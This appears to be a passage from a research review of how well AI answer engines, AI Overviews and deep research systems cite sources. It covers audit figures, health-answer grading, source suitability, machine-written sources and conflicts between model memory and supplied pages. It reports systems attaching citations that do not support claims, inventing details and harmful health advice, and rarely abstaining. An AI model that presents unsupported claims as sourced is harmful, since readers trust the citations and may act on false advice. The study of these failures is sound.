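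Participants clicked on about one source per query with an answer engine and about four with Google, though much of this difference may be because Google offers more links. Comparing only answer engine queries avoids that problem. Participants clicked on an average of 0.48 sources when a question leaned towards their own opinion, such as "Why should zoos exist?" for someone in favour of zoos, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. So people check least when they already agree, which makes unsupported claims that suit the reader the most likely to go unnoticed.

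*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) turned these complaints into eight automatic measures. The researchers sent 303 questions, 168 on debate topics and 135 from the specialists, to the public websites of several answer engines and deep research systems, and reported results as of August 2025. GPT-5 then compared the statements in each answer with every page the answer listed, about 80,000 checks in all. The table shows two of the measures: the share of relevant statements that no listed page supports, and the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

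| System | Statements without support on any listed page | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 with search | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
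| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

On these figures, most deep research systems did much worse than ordinary answer engines, and GPT-5 deep research did much better. But some of the numbers are hard to believe. If 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had no support on any listed page, hardly any citations on them could be correct, yet 58% of Perplexity's citations count as correct. Both figures could hold if most of the correct citations were on sentences that GPT-5 had classed as filler, but according to its instructions, sentences with citations are almost never filler.

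Another oddity is that the unsupported share for GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 with search and You.com ARI is exactly 100% minus the share of statements that GPT-5 judged relevant to the question. Nothing in the definitions requires this, so it may be a mistake in compiling the results, and it affects the best score in the table. Gemini's citation figure is also ten points lower in the text (40.3%) than in the table. The results for the first four systems, with 23% to 47% of statements unsupported, have no such obvious problems, but they still depend on a judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks).

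An answer can also have a high support score and still be one-sided, since every sentence in it could have a good citation. GPT-5 deep research gave mostly arguments for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly arguments against a ban when asked why it should not be. Venkit and colleagues classed 54.7% of its answers to debate questions as one-sided, meaning that they lacked statements for one side, compared with 94.8% for Copilot Think Deeper.

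### AI Overviews on trending queries

The two largest recent audits cover AI Overviews, and their results differ widely. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews on trending queries in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from the 7,491 they could check. They found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

Most of these claims, 6.98% of the total, were not addressed by any cited page. One overview said Coachella festival tickets were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. Cited pages contradicted another 2.66%. For example, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.39%, the sources conflicted, as when two pages gave different release years for the film *Good Grief*.

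The unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. Of the checked overviews, 41.9% had no unsupported claims. If every claim had the same 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims, the average number, would have had none. In 205 overviews (2.7%), the sources supported fewer than half the claims.

Google was probably not at fault for some of the unsupported claims. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, because many of the queries were requests such as "weather today". Google took the temperatures and wind speeds from live data, and the researchers' software often read the cited page hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Announcements of school closures caused the same problem. This should have little effect on the overall result, since only 128 of the overviews were in the climate category.

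Social media and video pages matter more, because Xu and colleagues didn't read them. Of the 9,449 claims they labeled omitted or incorrect, 5,658 were in overviews that cited at least one such page. They calculate that if the unread pages supported all 5,658, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. This is too generous, because under their own rules a claim that a cited article contradicts would still count as unsupported even if an unread video supported it. If the unread pages supported only the omitted claims among the 5,658, the share would drop to about 6.7%.

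The true rate could also be higher than 11%. To test the verifier, two people rechecked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels. Only 40 of these verdicts came from the 89% of claims that it called supported, and two of the 40 were too generous. If one in 20 of the claims labeled "clear" were unsupported, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points.

After Xu and colleagues removed queries that depended on live data, the share of supported claims ranged from about 86% in shopping to 93.7% in politics and 94.8% in health. The health figure comes from only 74 overviews, because about half of the trending queries were about sports.

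An overview that passes such a check may have changed by the next day. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different dates and found identical text in only 0.06% of pairs. The overviews mostly cited different pages too. A support rate therefore describes overviews in general, and a user who repeats a query will probably get an answer that nobody has checked.

### AI Overviews on health questions

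Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with a grading scheme written by physicians. They were longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

By the corrected estimate, the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be scored. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages.

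Overviews were more likely to have no citations when a poor answer could do more harm. Of the overviews for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as low risk, 6.4% had no citations, compared with 17.6% for high-risk questions. Long questions explain some of this difference, since the shares were 4.3% and 7.5% among single questions of 44 words or fewer.

GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews by the physicians' criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The overviews earned 38.2% of all available points. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. The completeness score was low partly because the overviews averaged 283 words, while the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot answers. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% were for errors.

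The errors that did occur could be serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims that a good answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check for factual errors would have missed much of this, since 93.4% of the overviews given one passed. Overviews did better on emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, though people in the other 21 or so might have waited too long.

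In a 2025 document that Xu and colleagues quote, Google says that it shows overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds them back on sensitive, rapidly evolving or dangerous topics. Consistent with this, overviews appeared on only 7.5% of trending politics queries, but they appeared on 26.6% of trending health queries, about twice the overall rate, and on nearly all the HealthBench questions. Google may have had high confidence in those health answers, but judging by the physicians' criteria, that confidence often seems to have been misplaced.

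### Why the two audits differ so much

The two audits examined the same Google feature within about six months. The sources did not support 11.0% of claims in one audit and an estimated 43.3% of cited statements in the other. The product may have changed in that time, but the audits also differed in many other ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Trending queries, about half on sports | Health questions, often long |
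| **Pages checked** | All readable pages cited in the overview | Only pages attached to the statement |
| **Unit** | Atomic claims | Paragraphs or bullet points |
| **Advice to the reader** | Left out | Included |
| **Claims without a citation** | Checked against all cited pages | Counted separately |
| **Verifier** | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi, with a correction |
| **Unsupported** | 11.0% | 43.3% of scorable cited statements |

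The subject of the questions probably isn't the main reason, because health had the highest support rate of any topic in the trending audit. Length isn't either, because HallOumi's raw support rate rose only from 47.1% to 49.9% when Agnoli and colleagues restricted the analysis to short, single questions. Difficulty made a similarly small difference, with raw rates of 52.2% for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex.

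The correction for HallOumi's strictness already accounts for about ten points. Another test helps separate the verifier's effect from that of the rest of the procedure. According to Agnoli and colleagues, HallOumi's developer, Oumi, used the same model to evaluate AI Overviews for a *New York Times* article in April 2026 and found 67% support, 20 points above Agnoli and colleagues' own raw figure. If HallOumi made errors at the same rates in both tests, the corrected figure for Oumi's test would be about 86%, close to the 89% in the trending audit. This calculation is rough because the error rates could easily differ between sets of questions, but it suggests that a strict verifier can't explain most of the difference.

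The result probably depends a great deal on which pages a checker uses. Venkit and colleagues give a sample answer that lists five pages. It looks good if the checker can use any of them, because they support five of its six relevant statements. But three of its seven citations point to pages that don't support the statements they're attached to. An AI Overview on a trending query cites about eight pages, so there are many other pages that might support a claim when its own link doesn't.

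How a study treats advice may matter almost as much. Xu and colleagues instructed their model to skip advice and recommendations when it extracted claims, so their verifier would never have checked "Keep the child awake," which the health audit counted as an unsupported statement. Health answers contain a lot of advice, so their 94.8% support rate for trending health queries leaves out much of what a patient would act on.

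The trending audit used live data and did not read videos, which made its results look worse. The health audit applied a lenient rule to bullet points and counted uncited statements separately, which made its overviews look better.

Nobody seems to have applied both procedures to the same overviews, although both teams have released their data and code. Until someone does, the choice between the two figures depends on how people check answers. A person who reads all the cited pages will find support for most claims, but one who clicks only the link beside a sentence will much more often find none. The specialists in Venkit and colleagues' user study opened about one source per answer, so the stricter rule is closer to what users experience.

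### Support, source quality and accuracy

Xu and colleagues rated the cited websites with a credibility score based on assessments by experts and the public, and concluded that source quality and claim support were largely independent. This makes sense, because a model can misrepresent a good newspaper as easily as a poor blog. It also means that a company can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing more reputable sites. The score is rather coarse, however, because it rates whole websites instead of individual pages, and it covered only 60% of the links.

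In the health audit, how well sources supported an overview's statements didn't predict its score for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may have written mainly from memory, perhaps adding suitable links afterwards. They also suggest that the pages may have been out of date or missing the advice that physicians wanted. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

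The measurements may also hide a real relationship. Each cited overview had only about four scorable statements, so one wrong verdict from HallOumi could change its support rate by 25 points. Noise of this size pushes a correlation towards zero. The comparison between overviews with and without citations avoids this problem because it doesn't use HallOumi, and it also showed no difference.

A more basic difficulty is that the two scores measure different failures. Overviews lost most of their points for omissions, while a support score covers only what an answer includes. An overview that copies two correct sentences from a hospital's website would have perfect support but might still omit the warning signs a patient needs to know. A better test would compare support scores between overviews that made the harmful claims physicians had warned about and overviews that didn't. If the harmful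 overviews had no less support, checking citations would do little to protect patients from the most dangerous answers.

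## Which pages are used as evidence

Even a faithful answer can mislead if its sources were poorly chosen. Answer engines choose pages differently from ordinary search engines, and their choices change more from one search to the next.

### Answer engines and ordinary rankings

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared the sources that three Google products returned for the same queries: the first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview, and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, and 7,439 produced sources from all three. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.18 for overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 for overviews and Gemini. The lists had about nine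 pages each, so an overview typically shared fewer than three pages with the ordinary results.

Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of the domains cited in overviews also appeared on the first page of ordinary results. This seems to conflict with the finding by Grossman and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues compared whole websites, while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages. If an overview links to one page of a hospital's website and the ordinary results list another, only the website comparison counts a match. The two studies also used different queries.

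Low overlap doesn't mean the overview's choices are worse, since Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's than with its own overviews. The kinds of sites on each list are more informative. The top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the top source in an overview and 32.6% for Gemini's. Across the whole list, the share of sources from these popular sites was 1.3 percentage points lower for overviews than for ordinary results, but the top positions matter more because an overview shows three sources and hides the rest behind a button. Government and educational sites also appeared less often in overviews and Gemini's sources than in ordinary results, and YouTube appeared more often.

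On questions about American politicians, sites with medium or low credibility ratings made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews, 15.0% in Gemini's answers and 10.6% in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues find this concerning. But overviews differ from ordinary results by less than one point, and only about half the sources were rated.

Publishers cause some of the difference themselves. A website can block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may train on and cite the site's pages. The *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature* all block it, and Gemini never cited any of them. Google says blocking has no effect on AI Overviews, yet sites that block it also appeared less often in overviews than in ordinary results. The study can't show why, since these sites may have other things in common, such as paywalls.

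### Stability across runs and wordings

To test stability, Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, then varied the location and device. They also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The table uses rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list.

| Change between the two searches | AI Overview | Gemini | Ordinary results |
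|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Location | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.84 |
| Device | 0.53 | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Trivial edit to the query | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A trivial edit to the query lowered the overlap in sources by 29% for overviews and only 4% for Gemini. Gemini's sources changed about as much when the query stayed the same, so the smaller drop doesn't make it more dependable. The more an overview's sources changed, the more its text tended to change (correlation 0.62).

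Two people who ask the same question in slightly different words may therefore get answers based on largely different pages. One search gives an auditor only weak evidence of what an engine usually cites, and a publisher's page may appear in one overview by chance.

### Suitable sources and faithful citations

A website's general reputation is only a rough guide to whether an engine should cite it, since a forum may be the best source on a programming error but a bad one on drug doses. CiteTrace, the dataset introduced in *Verified Misguidance*, therefore scores source suitability, meaning whether a kind of source is credible enough for the subject.

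The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose subjects where a good answer needs expertise and companies have a commercial interest in the answer. In March and April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. GPT-4o mini then gave each of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

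| Score | What it compares | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of purpose | The aim of the question and the aim of the page | A promotional page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Source suitability | The subject and the type of source | A personal blog cited on medicine | 27.1% |
| Fidelity | The citing text and the page | A claim that doesn't appear on the page | 30.6% |

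The first two scores come from lookup tables that panels of experts checked. Wikis and forums, for example, get 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. Because the table rates types of source rather than individual pages, a careful blog post by a cardiologist fails and a sloppy page from a health ministry passes.

The 30.6% in *Verified Misguidance* consists of citations whose page offers no support (24.5%) or only tangential evidence (about 6%). The paper describes these citations as ones that "distort their sources", which is loose, because the fidelity scale has separate levels for text that drops an important qualifier and for text that overstates or reverses the page, and neither counts as a failure. The figure is closer to the rates of unsupported claims in other audits than to a measure of how often models distort what they read.

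Unsuitable sources were more common in medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than in other subjects (21.1%). Some of this gap comes from the scoring. No type of source scores below 3 for shopping, travel or everyday topics, so a citation on those subjects can't be rated unsuitable.

#### The trade-off between models

None of the ten models had low failure rates on both of the main scores, fidelity and suitability, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 failed on suitability in only 8.0% of its citations but on fidelity in 42.3%, and it took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on fidelity in 12.3% of its citations and on suitability in 30.1%, and it took 31.8% of its citations from blogs and social media.

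Figures in *Verified Misguidance* suggest that failures on fidelity and suitability were not statistically independent. They imply that about 6.6% of citations failed on both, whereas independence would give $0.306 \times 0.271$, or 8.3%. The two failures therefore coincided somewhat less often than chance would predict, which fits the trade-off between models. The paper nevertheless calls the failures independent, because the share of citations that failed all three tests (0.42%) equals the product of the three separate rates.

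The way the researchers extracted the citing text may exaggerate the trade-off. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity put citation markers inside the answer, so the researchers took a window of two sentences around each marker, which can include claims the citation wasn't meant to support. Anthropic and Google return the cited passage separately. This difference would make GPT-5 look less faithful than Claude Haiku even if they were equally good. It can't explain the whole gap, because Perplexity's reasoning model also uses markers and only 18.0% of its citations failed on fidelity.

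#### Provider and model

The provider accounted for 96% of the variance between models in suitability and 88% in fidelity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the smaller Haiku by less than one percentage point in fidelity and by 1.6 points in suitability. Perplexity's reasoning model had a lower rate of fidelity failures than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but their suitability rates were within two points of each other. This pattern makes sense if the provider's search system largely determines which pages a model receives, and the model determines how the answer uses them.

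The evidence for that explanation is only moderate. "Provider" covers the search system, the model family, the company's hidden instructions and the citation format, and the study can't separate their effects. The study also tested only two models per provider. If the calculation used one average per model, sorting the ten models into five random pairs would explain 44% of the variance on average by chance, so 44% is a fairer baseline than zero.

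#### Limits of the scores

The researchers could fetch only 58.3% of the cited pages. Forums, blogs and social media blocked their software most often, so the researchers treat their failure rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for suitability, where they estimate that including the missing pages would raise the failure rate by 7 to 9 points in medicine, law and finance. The fidelity failure rate may not be a lower bound, because nobody knows whether the missing pages supported their claims more or less often than the others. The two-sentence windows probably raise the fidelity failure rate.

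The judge agreed well with human annotators in the comparison of verifiers, but because it assigned every label, any consistent error, such as being too strict about tangential evidence, would affect the whole dataset. The ranking of models stayed mostly the same when the failure thresholds changed, so the comparisons of suitability are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Readers can't tell from an answer's conclusion how good its sources are. On a question about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed on fidelity. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations failed on fidelity.

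### Machine-written sources

Some of the pages that answer engines cite were written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their public websites. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a classifier trained to tell human from machine writing, labeled about 16% of these as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

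The reliability of the 16% figure depends on the detector, Pangram. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they generated with recent models, and it classified all 400 correctly. They then tried 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram flagged only 72 (68.6%) as AI-generated. GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 73, but the two gave different results for 19 articles.

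If Pangram misses the same share of machine-written text among the cited pages as among the 105 articles, and never flags human writing, the true share of machine-written pages is $0.16 / 0.686$, or about 23%. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. That rate would lower the estimate only to about 22%. If people wrote some of the 105 articles, Pangram missed fewer machine-written articles than it seems, and the true share is closer to 16%.

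A harder problem is that the human-written test texts may not represent company blogs, advocacy sites, or pages whose writers used AI only to fix the grammar. Those texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they couldn't confirm the labels that way.

The reported shares of cited pages that Pangram flagged were 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share is too low because it divides the flagged pages by all 10,453 that ChatGPT cited, including those that Pangram never checked. This error is too small to explain Copilot's lead. Of the flagged pages, 97.1% were outside the 25 most cited domains, on sites that the engines mostly cited once or twice. A blocklist of sites well known for such pages would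 therefore miss most of them.

Machine-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were. But they make it harder to judge how much evidence supports a claim. If a model rewrites one article as ten pages, they look like ten sources but contain no more evidence than the original article.

### Disagreement among honest pages

Even good pages often disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even though the questions were unambiguous. The model then has to choose a page, combine the pages or report that they disagree.

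For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had it answer the question. They then calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

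With four of the five models, all except GPT-4, paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often. The researchers also edited the paragraphs and compared the effects with that of a neutral edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it.

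This result is easy to overstate. The models received no web addresses, publishers or dates, which are the signs of credibility a careful reader would probably check first. All five models are also long out of date.

A recent overview made the kind of mistake that Wan and colleagues would predict. Hours before a boxing match in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", and the overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that Paul had won. No accurate page could have named a winner yet, so the satirical post matched the question best.

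#### Named sources and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, supplied the information that Wan and colleagues had left out. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, so that the models couldn't know the answer from training. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change in the probability of answer A, the one in the first table:

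$$P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

The models did use this information. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

All 13 models reversed this preference when the same social media user's table appeared twice, favouring it over the government agency's table even though the second copy added no new source. When two social media users shared a single table, the models still favoured the agency's. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models more than adding a second person behind it.

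Simple instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Most models also rarely abstained. Seven gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability below 3%, even though the tables could not settle the question.

Schuster and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering, so a current answer engine may do better. The weakness would still matter a lot on the web, where newspapers reprint agency stories and websites copy one another. Anyone who wants to change an answer also has an obvious way to exploit it.

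#### When to report a disagreement

Some disagreements disappear once the answer is more specific. In Wan and colleagues' data, pages disagree about whether coral snakes live in Africa because some are about Old World species and others are about American ones. Pages about the Florida panther disagree partly because the population has recently grown. In these cases, the answer only needs to name the species or give the date. If the evidence is divided, the answer should report the disagreement and attribute each view. Presenting a wrong page's claim as an equal alternative would mislead the reader.

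Ordinary measures of support don't test for this, because they accept a claim if any page supports it. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, it answered with an unqualified yes, although some of the pages it retrieved mentioned exceptions such as severe allergies. Their measure, ConflictScore, compares each claim with every page separately. One version counts the share of claims that some pages support and others contradict. The other averages, over all claims,

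$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

where $D^+$ is the set of pages that support the claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it. A lower score is better. An unqualified yes to the vaccination question scores badly, while a yes that mentions the exceptions can agree with all the pages.

In one experiment, three models wrote short reports from conflicting pages on 100 topics. In each model's reports, 51–54% of claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking for balance lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and more detailed instructions made one model do worse. But a report can score badly even when it describes a disagreement fairly. "One study found a link and another found none" may be split into two claims, each of which some page contradicts. The results therefore don't show that the models hid half the disagreements.

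Telling a model which of its claims conflicted, then asking it to answer again, worked somewhat better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points across four models. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after seeing that several pages claimed otherwise.

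AI Overviews often take a side on debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of overviews on these questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these overviews may have given the other side further down, but many readers won't read that far.

### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

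The opposite mistake is to treat a false claim as one side of a real debate. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam of ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, looked for this mistake in Google searches over a week in January 2026. They searched for two conspiracy theories. One holds that aircraft trails are secret weather or climate modification ("chemtrails"), and the other that "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, are a plot to monitor and control residents. For each topic, they compared neutral queries with ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

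The believers' wording produced notably different overviews. Most rejected the conspiracy theory, but often just by calling it misinformation, without explaining what was wrong with it. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One overview's sources included a book on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. Ordinary results also included links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

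The 12.5% figure depends on how strictly the researchers judged the overviews. Their main example compares 15-minute cities with smart cities and says that critics focus on "the control aspect". Other reviewers might have passed this overview, because critics do focus on control, and people can worry about surveillance technology without believing in a plot.

The effect of a query's wording is harder to dismiss. A Google spokesperson said that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". If a query uses the vocabulary of people who believe a conspiracy theory, the best match may be a page by another believer, and the model then starts from slanted sources. Google demoted problematic results about chemtrails after researchers criticized the company in 2015, and overviews on that topic now rarely mention the theory. The worse results for 15-minute cities suggest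 that such corrections protect users mainly from theories Google already knows about.

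## Why answers depart from the pages supplied

Even when a search finds good pages, the model can depart from them. It may rely instead on what it learned in training, or fill in what the pages leave out. Large amounts of text and handovers between agents add further errors. An otherwise accurate claim may still sound more certain than its source.

### Memory against the page

Abbas and colleagues create conflicts between a model's memory and the pages it is given by changing numbers in the pages. Other researchers ask a question without documents to record the model's remembered answer, then ask it again with a false statement in the context, such as that the capital of Poland is London. In these tests, an answer that is faithful to the supplied text is therefore usually factually wrong.

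*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two older tests with very different results. Models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time in the test by Longpre and colleagues (2021), but followed the page about 96% of the time in the one by Xie and colleagues (2024). Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest still fitted the original name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that fluency matters. All 31 of their models gave the page's answer more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement.

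Jeripity Venkata ran a newer test with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The document supplied with each question was a single false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and question only | 99% | 98% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
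| Model has already given its own answer | 85% | 84% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

The instruction made by far the largest difference, so an answer engine's hidden instructions may affect its faithfulness as much as the choice of model does. The last two rows come from only 100 of the questions, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

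The second row is harder to interpret. After the model answered, it received a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence. When models kept their original answer, it may have been because they had already given it, or because the message warned of a conflict. In this version, well-known facts were harder to override. Claude gave the false answer for 95% of the most obscure facts and 72% of the best-known ones.

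In a version where a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it accepted the false sentence about 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong. The models' remembered answers were right for only 40–62% of the questions, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong guess, but this doesn't explain the high rates.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory, though the largest they tested had only 32 billion parameters. One reason is that larger models know more. Some of the smallest models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, so they had no remembered answer to use instead of the page's. Wording affected the use of memory much more than size did. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the use of memory by up to 95 percentage points.

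They also looked for the point inside a model where one answer wins. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens reads each layer's output as if it were the last. At layer $\ell$, they measured

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P(\text{page's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer}).$$

A positive value favours the page. In every family of models, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

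Current commercial models rarely depart from a page that plainly answers the question, even when the answer is false. They are more likely to answer from memory when the page is less direct or gives no answer.

### Gaps in the pages

If the pages don't answer the question, a faithful model should abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models do this. They call a context sufficient if it allows a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. An answer engine could apply this definition to a live question because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified contexts as sufficient or not with 93% accuracy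 on 115 human-labeled cases.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini to judge whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer the questions in three standard test sets. In Musique, where an answer combines two to four facts, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

Models abstained less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without them and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents did answer many of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the models also gave some wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

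The models were right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the model combined the text with its memory, so the answer was true but not faithful to the pages. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to recall the role from memory.

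These models date from 2024, and newer ones may decline to answer more readily. But the news search tools the Tow Center tested in 2025 also invented details of articles they could not find.

### Irrelevant and excessive text

Extra pages might do harm by making the context longer or by resembling the page that has the answer. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects with 270 questions about long documents. It tested each model with the right document alone, then added either four documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer or four of similar length chosen without regard to topic.

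| Model | Right document alone | Plus four on the same topic | Plus four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

GPT-5 mini lost more accuracy from similar documents than from random ones, and Gemini lost little from either. The effects are small. GPT-5 mini's four-point gap between the two kinds of document amounts to about 11 questions in a single run, and the similar documents were also slightly longer. Similar documents are still the relevant case for an answer engine, because a search engine returns pages on the question's topic.

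Length alone did more harm in older models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant essays between a problem and the question about it. When they padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. So it could find the text and still fail to use it. In a similar test, even 30,000 blank spaces lowered Claude 3.5's score by about 68 points, but GPT-4o's by only one. The small effect of random documents in *MUDDLE* suggests that length affects newer models less, although most of the tasks were different.

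### Search depth and citation support

Deep research systems collect far more text than ordinary answer engines. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied how much two models could search before writing a report, capping tool calls (requests to run a search or open a page) at seven levels from 2 to 150. A language model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

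| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
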